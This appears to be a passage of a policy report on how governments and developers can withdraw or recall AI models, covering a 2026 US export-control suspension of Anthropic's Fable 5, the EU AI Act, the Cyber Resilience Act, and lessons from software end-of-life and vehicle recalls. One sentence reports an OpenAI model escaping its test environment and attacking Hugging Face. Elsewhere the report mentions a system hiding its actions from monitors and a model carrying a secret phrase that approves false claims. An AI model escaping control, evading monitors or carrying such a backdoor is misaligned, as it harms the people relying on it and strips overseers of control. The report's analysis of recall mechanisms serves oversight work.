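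Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It claimed that weaker models could do the same, based on its own tests, in which even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and told reporters that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". She called the order an own goal. Other critics, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the American and British governments had both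 reviewed Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The government may have had other reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks that the models' known hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That is a reason to be careful with Mythos-class models in general, but it doesn't show that the Amazon report had made Fable 5 more dangerous than it was at release.

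According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its "evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot check it.

### What customers lost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days. They had had access for only three days before that, so few can have relied on it for anything important. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have done much more damage.

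Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms also lost the models. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for restoring Fable 5 on its own services, but promised the cloud platforms only that it would restore the model there as quickly as possible. Buying Claude through a cloud company therefore did not protect a business from the withdrawal.

Some businesses may not have known that they were using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to look for sales tools, coding programs and automated agents that called either model indirectly, and especially for software that switches to the newest model automatically. It also told them to check whether suppliers were still sending requests to a suspended model, and to record when their own access stopped. Anthropic's older models still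 worked, but a customer might need to test one, or check its promises to its own clients, before switching.

Nobody outside the government knew what would end the suspension. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Customers needed the same information to decide whether to wait or rebuild their products.

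Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### The "is informed" letter and the "deemed export" rule

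Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. It usually imposes them by publishing a rule. An "is informed" letter is faster because BIS only has to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS does not have to publish the letter, and Kessler told the House committee that other departments did not need to review it.

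Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, which made it much broader than earlier letters. Those typically required chip companies to get a licence before supplying particular customers in China, and often came before a public rule, as Just Security explains in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for excluding Legion's staff in Canada.

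The "deemed export" rule in US export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule applies to an Anthropic engineer from France who works directly with the weights, but it is much less clear that it applies to a French student in Boston who asks Fable 5 a question.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access is not an export, because a student who uses the model receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code, so Anthropic has not released the technology. BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The House also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

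Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay replies that engineers can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, suggests that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. But the letter restricted whole models, and most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with hacking. The government's case looks weak as applied to ordinary users, although a court might have deferred to it on national security.

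### If a customer had held the weights

Lutnick's letter stopped two hosted models within hours because Anthropic could do everything the letter required. If a German bank had installed Fable 5 in its own data centre on 10 June, it could probably have gone on using the model while everyone else was locked out. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer from then on, but the bank's copy would already have left the United States. The letter was also addressed to Anthropic and would not have ordered the bank to do anything.

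The order could have made the bank's copy harder to repair. If Anthropic had trained a safer version, it would have needed an export licence to send the new weights to Germany, and its foreign researchers could not have worked on the repair. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could exclude some of the people best placed to fix the problem. A government that wants to withdraw a delivered model should therefore exempt repairs and the staff who make them.

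A licence lease might have changed the outcome. BIS's traditional exemption for hosted software assumed that foreign users received neither code nor "a software license key", according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By the same reasoning, sending the bank a key to keep its copy running might count as a new export. If so, Anthropic would have had to stop renewing the lease, and the bank's copy would have stopped working when the lease expired. An order about future exports could then have worked as a recall, as long as the developer had built in the lease before delivery.

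The government would otherwise have needed the bank's cooperation or an order from a German or European authority. For a copy in an American customer's data centre, it would have needed a law that restricts use as well as export.

### The 2025 control on model weights

The Biden administration had already issued an export control for weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations whose developers had not published the weights, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains.

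This rule would have covered the delivery of a model to the German bank, but not the bank's use of a hosted model, whose weights need not leave the United States. Lutnick's letter had the opposite effect. Neither measure required customers to return weights they already had, and the 2025 rule did not apply to published weights.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration told BIS staff not to enforce the rule. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although many accounts date the original rule's repeal to May 2025. The control was still formally in place when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he relied on other provisions.

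The November rule is mainly about chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this with lawfully bought chips have 90 days to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

BIS can't easily take back chips from a data centre in another country, so it threatens to cut off the next delivery. If a foreign customer refused to delete a dangerous model, BIS could similarly block its access to newer American models. Like a developer's own refusal to supply upgrades, this would put pressure only on a customer that wanted the newer models.

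### The ban on Kaspersky software

The American ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software cut off updates to software that people already had. In June 2024 the Commerce Department concluded that the Russian government could use the company's products to spy on Americans or sabotage their computers. The ban relied on powers over technology from foreign adversaries, which would not apply to an American developer such as Anthropic.

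The department stopped new sales on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September. It did not order anyone to remove the software. People and businesses could legally keep using it at their own risk, although the department strongly advised them to switch.

Stopping the updates was still an effective way to get rid of antivirus software, which needs constant information about new threats. After a few months without updates, most customers would have had good reason to replace it. A model does not depend on updates in this way. The insurer's claims model would process next year's claims about as well without contact with the developer, and would keep approving false ones.

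In September 2024 Kaspersky went further than the order required by using its update system to replace its software on many Americans' home computers with UltraAV, another company's product. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some were alarmed to find an unfamiliar program. A vendor with a working update channel can evidently remove its software from many computers within days. Customers will be less upset if they know in advance what will be removed and what will replace it.

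The US government had earlier ordered software actually removed from its own computers. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find their Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to begin it. The order worked on copies already installed because it was addressed to the agencies that had them. Allowing 30 days to find the copies suggests that the agencies did not have a reliable list.

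### American rules since July 2026

The Fable 5 suspension has not led to a public procedure for withdrawing models. On 2 June, ten days before the suspension order, President Trump had signed an executive order asking officials to set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days early. The executive order disclaimed any power to require a licence for new models but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini observes, did not mention export controls.

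Officials reportedly finished the scheme in early August and have not published it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only, because developers saw what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch only in July. Kessler lent this reading some support by telling the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the new process. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but it accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

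Members of Congress proposed several laws over the summer. They had a new reason to do so after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the incident as a rallying cry for regulation. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the closest of the bills to a recall law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July.

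The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very expensive AI system and offer it through a hosted service or something similar. They would have to be able to stop the system answering, shut it down completely and cut off particular users. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company would have to save the weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. A company that ignored an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

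A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Anthropic had no such timetable for seeking review in June.

The emergency power would not have covered the Fable 5 case, however, because the government can use it only after an incident. The bill's list of incidents includes ten deaths, $100 million in damage, and a system that hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal nobody intended. A newly discovered jailbreak isn't on the list. The chemistry model that could plan the production of a nerve agent wouldn't qualify either, unless somebody used it and the result met one of the other tests. The bill would leave the developer to withdraw such a model on its own.

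The bill also does not make clear what it would require for delivered copies. A developer that only delivered weights would probably not be covered, since the bill applies to companies that offer a hosted service or a similar mechanism. A company that sells the same model both ways would be covered, and "shut down such technology" might then mean every copy. Anthropic could not shut down a copy like the Pentagon's. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

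### California's SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they started training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

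Legislators had limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control after people who publish weights objected that they could not switch off a stranger's copy. The limit was reasonable, since it makes little sense to punish a company for failing to do the impossible. But it also meant that a developer could reduce its duty by handing over the weights. The rule would have stopped covering a customer's copy on the day of delivery, even if a licence lease would have made that copy easy to stop.

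A stricter law could require developers to build a lease or a remote control into the most dangerous models before delivery, while they can still add one. Developers and military customers would both have reasons to object, and the law would not work for published weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, and said smaller models used for sensitive tasks could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

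### The EU's powers to recall

Unlike any American law, the EU AI Act explicitly provides for the recall of AI. Its definition of recall covers any measure "aiming to achieve" certain results, including disabling a system. This wording helps a provider that has already delivered copies to customers. If the provider promptly sends instructions, stops renewing leases and follows up with each customer, it has taken measures aimed at a recall, even if one customer ignores them.

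The strictest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate and tell the authorities.

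The Act also places duties on customers, as the 2017 order to remove Kaspersky software did, but the Act's duties apply to private businesses as well as public bodies. Under Article 26, a business that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Under Article 79, a national authority can order either the provider or the business using the system to take corrective action, usually within 15 working days. If a European hospital refused to give up a faulty sepsis monitor because its licence had a year to run, the authority could order the hospital itself to act. The developer would have to persuade the authority, but it could do so without a recall clause.

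Many business uses are not high-risk. The Act's list includes pricing life and health insurance, but not processing motor claims, so the insurer with the tampered model would probably fall outside these rules. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Models such as Claude, GPT and Mistral's larger models come under a separate part of the Act, whatever customers use them for. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding. The Fable 5 dispute ended in a similar way, but the Commission would be following a published procedure. A provider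 that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines recall for AI systems and treats a model as a component of a system, so the meaning of "recall the model" is less certain. If the Commission asked Mistral to recall a model that a bank runs on its own servers, Mistral could disable any licence lease, tell the bank to delete the weights and ask for a certificate of deletion. But Article 93 gives the Commission power only over the provider. If the bank refused, Mistral would need a right in its contract, or a national authority would have to act against a system the bank had built with the model.

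Orders are harder to apply to derivative models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission would therefore usually have to direct an order about a fine-tuned model to the original developer, even if that developer did not know the model existed.

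EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to apply from that August. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on time.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers releasing new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models, including Article 93 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 to comply |
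| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

For the next year, a European authority will have more power to make a developer recall a general-purpose model than to make a business stop using a high-risk system under Articles 26 and 79. Authorities can still act under older product safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

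### Liability for a model the developer can still update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives developers a financial reason to deal with copies they have already delivered. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, so a patient harmed by a faulty sepsis monitor could claim. Businesses can't, so the insurer could not use the Directive to recover money it had paid out on false claims.

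A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence would not help the developer of a model that someone had tampered with before delivery, but it might help if attackers discovered a new way to manipulate a model two years later. The manufacturer loses the defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within its control, and the Directive treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control.

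The D.C. Circuit's ruling gave developers a reason not to keep an off switch. The Directive makes going without one a less attractive way to limit liability in Europe, because a developer that can send a customer a repaired version may still have control in the legal sense. The developer can protect itself better by supplying the repair and keeping proof of when it did so. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it.

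A developer's lawyers may still hesitate to announce a recall, since courts must take recalls into account when deciding whether a product was defective. Delay is riskier if people could get hurt, because every injury after the developer learns of the fault could bring another claim, and the developer's own records would show that it knew.

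## What software end-of-life and product recalls achieved

No AI developer seems to have published how many delivered copies of a model a withdrawal reached. Software companies and regulators have been withdrawing other products for decades, and some have counted how many stayed in use. A withdrawal usually takes effect within days if the vendor can disable the product, but the product can remain in use for years if the vendor only ends support or asks users to act.

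| Case | What the vendor did | When | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Flash | Built a block into the player | January 2021 | No public count |
| Windows 10 | Ended free updates | October 2025 | Over 40% of Windows users at the cut-off, about 26% four months later |
| Windows XP | Issued a patch three years after support ended | May 2017 | No reliable count |
| Log4j | Published a fixed version | December 2021 | 43% of downloads still faulty after a month, 13% after four years |
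| Kindle books | Deleted them remotely | July 2009 | Probably only on disconnected devices |
| VMware | Ended support for perpetual licences | From December 2023 | No public count, and the licences are still valid |

### Flash, Windows 10 and Windows XP

Flash Player ran games, animations and business applications in web browsers. In July 2017, Adobe announced that it would stop supporting the player on 31 December 2020, giving customers more than three years to replace anything that needed it. Adobe also told its business customers that the player would block Flash content from 12 January 2021. That date was built into the program, so Adobe didn't have to contact any computers on the day, much as a licence lease expires without a message from the developer.

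The block stopped Flash content from running, but Adobe warned that the player would stay on a computer until someone uninstalled it. Customers who still needed Flash could get it legitimately. Adobe's *Update on Flash Player EOL* refers businesses to HARMAN, which sold continued support, and names another distributor for mainland China. South Africa's tax authority released its own browser in January 2021 so that taxpayers could keep filling in forms built with Flash. A built-in cut-off date works well on ordinary users who do nothing, but less well on an organisation that depends on the product and has engineers to get round the block.

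When Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, it stopped only the free security updates, and the software kept running. ThaiCERT's *Over 40% of Global Windows 10 Users Face Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes hundreds of millions of computers that would keep working without fixes for newly discovered flaws. StatCounter, which estimates market share from website visits, put Windows 10 at 44.68% of Windows use at the end of 2025 and 26.45% in February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Has the death of Windows 10 finally begun?* (2026). StatCounter's monthly figures vary too much to show the exact size of that fall reliably. Windows Latest's *Windows 10's extended support ends in eight month* (2026) reports that 48% of home computers in Germany, about 21 million machines, still had Windows 10 in January.

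Customers could also buy more time. Extended updates cost individuals $30 a year, according to TechPowerUp. Microsoft set the price for businesses at $61 per computer for the first year, doubling each year for up to three years. The updates for individuals were due to end in October 2026, but *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support* (Gelling, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft had quietly added another year.

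Raising the price is a sensible way to move customers off a product that is merely old, but a bad way to withdraw a dangerous model, because the customers who most wanted to keep it would pay. When a vendor extends the deadline, customers also learn that they can wait for the next extension.

Microsoft ended general support for Windows XP in 2014, though some organisations paid for custom support. In May 2017 the WannaCrypt ransomware, also called WannaCry, spread around the world and disrupted England's National Health Service. Microsoft then gave everyone a patch for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, a step its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls "highly unusual". Microsoft had no general duty to patch XP, but infected computers could spread the ransomware to others.

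Microsoft's Windows XP patch against WannaCrypt probably did less than the publicity suggested. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in its supported systems in March, according to Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks (updated)* (2017). Kaspersky later estimated that about 98% of the infected computers it had seen ran Windows 7, which was still supported. Most victims could therefore have installed the fix two months earlier but hadn't. A developer that sends customers a repaired model should expect some of them not to install it, and needs to check whether they have.

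### Log4j and the parts nobody knew they had

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers take over a computer by getting the program to record a specially written line of text. The volunteers who maintain Log4j published fixed versions within days. Each company then had to find the component in its own software and replace it.

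Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, has tracked the share of Log4j downloads that are of vulnerable versions. A month after the flaw was disclosed, the share was 43%, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* (2022). SC Media UK's *Vulnerable Instances of Log4J Still Being Used* gives 40% for 2022 and 13% almost three years after the discovery. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) still puts it at roughly 13%, or nearly 40 million downloads in a year. The decline therefore stalled, even though the flaw was widely known in the industry and the fix was free.

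One neglected project can account for thousands of downloads, because many companies' systems fetch the same component automatically every time they rebuild a program. SC Media's *Widespread Log4Shell compromise lingers, report finds* nonetheless treats downloads as installations. But measurements of running software also show that vulnerable versions are still in use. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites the security company Contrast Security, which found them in 12% of Java applications in late 2024.

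Log4j is the closest software parallel to a faulty model with derivatives. SC Media attributes the continuing downloads partly to "set-and-forget" engineers, who pick a version once and never revisit it, and partly to indirect dependencies. A company may never see the name Log4j if its reporting tool uses a second tool that contains it. Similarly, someone who fine-tunes a merged model from Hugging Face can be three generations away from the original and not know they are using a derivative of it. The insurer whose contractor renamed its claims model has this problem on a small scale.

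Log4j's users could usually swap the faulty component for the fixed version and keep everything else. A customer with a full fine-tune of a model whose weights are faulty has to retrain it from a repaired original. Log4j's free and fairly simple repair still left about one application in eight exposed after three years, so a developer should expect worse from a recall that depends on customers finding and retraining their own derivatives.

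### Amazon's deleted books

In July 2009 Amazon found that a publisher had sold Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without the rights. It refunded the buyers and deleted the books from their devices wirelessly. The deletion probably reached nearly every connected Kindle, but a device with its wireless switched off would have kept the book until it next connected.

Amazon acted quickly but was still sued by Justin Gawronski, a high school student who had been making notes in *1984* for his summer homework. His notes survived, but he argued that they were useless without the passages they referred to (*Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books*, 2009). He also complained that Amazon had never told customers it could delete their books. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the deletion appeared to break Amazon's own terms of service. Amazon could locate and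 delete every copy, but its legal right to do so was doubtful.

Amazon settled that autumn, agreeing to restore customers' books and notes and to pay $150,000 in legal fees. It kept the power to delete books after a refund or failed payment, under a court order, or to protect against malicious software, according to Engadget's *Amazon clarifies Kindle book-deletion policy, can still delete books* (2009). The wording quoted in *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) allows deletion when "reasonably necessary to protect the consumer" or the operation of a device or its network.

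That is a safety trigger, so it can apply even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Like the one in Google's cloud terms, it does not mention outsiders. The case also suggests that customers may object most to losing their own work. A customer who loses a model but keeps its fine-tuning examples, test results and past answers has much less to sue over.

### Broadcom and the perpetual licences

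Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023. VMware's software lets one physical server do the work of many, and large organisations run much of their computing on it. Many had bought perpetual licences and paid separately for support. In December 2023 Broadcom announced that it would stop selling both and offer subscriptions instead, often to a bundle of products. Customers have reported price rises of 150% to 1,500%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Divorce settlement*.

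The perpetual licences remained valid, so Broadcom could not make anyone stop using the software, but it could refuse to fix it. AT&T believed its contract entitled it to two more years of support and asked a court to order Broadcom to provide it. The companies settled before a final ruling (Slaughter and May, *Navigating digital transformation*, 2025). The British supermarket chain Tesco is suing for £100 million. Tesco says that from 28 January 2026 it could get support for software it had already paid for only by buying a subscription bundle (Addleshaw Goddard, 2025). TechCentral.ie expects a court date in 2027 and reports that Tesco is already moving to other software.

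In a 2025 interim ruling, a Dutch court ordered Broadcom, VMware's owner, to supply updates, security fixes and technical help for up to two years while Rijkswaterstaat moved off VMware. Rijkswaterstaat is the government agency that looks after the Netherlands' main roads and waterways. The judge relied on a duty of care towards the customer. Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* reports a penalty of €250,000 a day for refusing, up to €25 million.

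These disputes are about money, and a judge would probably be less willing to order a supplier to keep a dangerous model running than to keep patching a safe program. But the Dutch ruling suggests that a supplier to essential services may have to help its customers leave. A developer that withdraws a model from a waterway authority should expect requests for a replacement and for engineers to install it. Broadcom's experience also shows that pressure works slowly on a customer who owns its copy. Two years after the announcement, even a company as large as Tesco had not finished moving.

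### How many recalled products get repaired

American carmakers have to report how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. The *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers recalls from 2010 to 2022. Major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles by the fifth quarterly report after a repair became available. The rate ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. NHTSA's later *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for 2012 to 2022. By either average, more than a third of the vehicles still had the defect over a year after free repairs became available.

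The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees recalls of goods such as toys, furniture and appliances. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, reports that companies had corrected 65% of the units in 865 closed cases. That figure includes goods still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are easy to find. For goods that consumers had already taken home, the rate was only about 6%, according to the Commission's data. The consumer rate is the better guide to delivered models, because a developer can withhold an unshipped copy without a recall.

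There is no comparable official rate for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes whether each recall is open or closed, but not the share of devices corrected. In 2011 Congress's auditors found that, in many of the most serious recalls, firms had been unable to correct or remove every device, partly because they could not locate the devices or the people using them. When Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis heart leads in 2007, it advised against routinely removing them from patients, because surgery could be more dangerous than leaving the lead in and monitoring it. A hospital that would lose its sepsis monitor if an AI model were withdrawn could similarly argue for a limited period of supervised use.

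### What persuades owners to respond

A recall works better when the maker knows who has the product. Recalls of cars up to three years old have a completion rate of around 87%. Owners of these cars usually still visit the dealer, who has their address. As a car ages and changes hands, the records become less accurate. NHTSA found that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address every year. One manufacturer estimated that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its letters. A pilot project that sent people door to door found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

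The repair also needs to be ready. About 80% of vehicles were repaired when the manufacturer offered a repair within 60 days, compared with about 50% when owners waited a year. NHTSA cautions that other differences between recalls could explain part of this gap. Frustration is still a plausible cause, because an owner who calls the dealer and is told there are no parts may not call again. For a withdrawn AI model, the equivalent of the part is a tested replacement.

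The recall of Takata's airbags shows how much persistence can achieve. The airbags could explode and throw metal at the driver. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says they had killed 27 people in the United States. Many of the cars were old, and replacement parts were scarce. By the fifth quarterly report, Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12% of its Takata vehicles, compared with 70% in its other recalls. Under a special order from NHTSA, manufacturers then contacted owners at least monthly, by post, email, phone and social media, in English, Spanish and sometimes other languages. They offered free towing, loan cars and repairs at the owner's home. The manufacturers eventually repaired almost 80% of the vehicles.

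Half of the eight manufacturers GAO interviewed thought owners paid more attention to a recall letter from a third party, such as the state office that registers their car. A business customer that suspects a developer of withdrawing a model to free up computers might likewise take a safety notice more seriously if it came from a regulator or an independent testing body.

Developers that license models to businesses start with a better record of their customers than any carmaker has. Perhaps hundreds of customers hold the weights, rather than millions, and each has signed a contract and named someone to receive notices. But if a customer passes a copy to a contractor, the developer will lose track of it, as a carmaker can with a used car, unless someone reports the transfer. The staff who signed the original contract will also eventually change jobs.

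### Repairs that need no visit

Manufacturers can now fix some vehicle defects by sending new software over a mobile network. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do almost nothing.

Tesla's five largest recalls in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 had completion rates between 96.5% and 99.7% after eight quarters. Tesla delivered all five repairs as software updates, including one for windows that could pinch a passenger's fingers. Its seven smaller recalls ranged from 69% to 89%, and several involved physical parts, such as loose seat bolts. NHTSA advises against comparing recalls because parts shortages and the age of the vehicles affect completion rates. But these are cars from one maker over roughly the same period, so the ease of the repair probably explains much of the gap.

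The window recall reached 99.3% of the roughly 1.1 million cars it covered, so up to about 7,700 may still have had the fault. Some would have been in storage or out of network range, where a remote order to stop an AI model would also fail.

### How a completion rate can mislead

NHTSA divides the number of vehicles repaired by the number recalled, excluding those the manufacturer reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach. It counts vehicles that were inspected and found to need no repair as repaired.

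Suppose a developer applied the same formula to 100 delivered copies of a model. Customers delete 60, and the developer cannot trace another 20. It would exclude those 20 and report 60 out of 80, or 75%, while as many as 40 copies could still be running. Excluding a stolen car is reasonable because the owner can't bring it in, but a stolen copy of a dangerous model may be the one that matters most, so a developer should report it separately rather than leave it out.

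The starting point of the count also matters. NHTSA starts counting when a repair is available, so if parts take a year to arrive, the fifth quarterly report describes the position more than two years after the manufacturer discovered the defect. NHTSA also cannot verify the numbers manufacturers submit. The CPSC has had trouble getting numbers at all. GAO found that, for recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of firms had submitted their monthly progress reports more than three-quarters of the time.

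A company's published recall figures can overstate how much of the recall is complete. Philips began recalling millions of breathing machines in 2021, and in 2023 the FDA objected to the company's published total of replacement machines and repair kits, saying that considerably fewer had gone to patients and equipment suppliers. A developer withdrawing a model could make the same mistake by counting the stop notices it has sent instead of the copies that have stopped running.

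A low correction rate can also mislead. The CPSC explains that consumers may hear of a recall and keep using the product, but more carefully, so the rate probably understates how well the warning worked. Others throw a cheap product away without telling anyone. Similarly, a business that deleted a withdrawn model but never returned the deletion certificate would count as a failure.

The completion rate of a model recall will be harder to measure than that of a car recall, because customers can copy model weights. If a developer has recorded 100 copies and a customer has made three unreported backups, the total is wrong before the recall begins. The share of customers who have deleted every copy would be a more reliable measure than the share of copies deleted, though it would count a customer running the model on a laptop the same as one serving a million people from a data centre.

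### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* lists the Act among the tighter rules that followed the Log4Shell flaw.

Manufacturers will have to fix security flaws for a support period that matches how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years unless the expected life is shorter. Manufacturers must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. They must also keep each security update available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A software maker may fix only the latest version if users of older versions can move to it without paying for the new version or for changes to their equipment.

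If a manufacturer has reason to believe during the support period that its product breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the product, as appropriate. National authorities can also order a recall. The Act uses an older product safety law's definition of "recall", which means getting a product back from the user. This definition suits physical goods better than software, because a user can copy a file before returning it. The EU AI Act's definition fits software better because it includes disabling a system.

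Only part of the Cyber Resilience Act applies so far.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Support periods, corrective action, recall and the remaining duties |

Since September, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users. This duty covers products already on the market, so it could apply to a copy that a customer installed years ago.

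It is uncertain how far the Act covers AI models. It defines software as computer code, and weights are data, but a developer usually delivers them with a program that the Act does cover. A secret phrase that makes the insurer's model approve false claims looks like a security flaw. The ability to plan a nerve agent is dangerous but is not a cybersecurity flaw, so the Act would probably not require a recall for it. The Act also excludes most models that customers reach only through a hosted service, and products made exclusively for defence or national security.

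From December 2027 manufacturers will also need a machine-readable list of the components in their software, which should make a vulnerable component like Log4j easier to find. The list only has to cover top-level components, meaning those the manufacturer chose directly. A similar list for a fine-tuned model would name the model it was tuned from, but could omit an earlier model where the fault began.

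### How far the comparison holds

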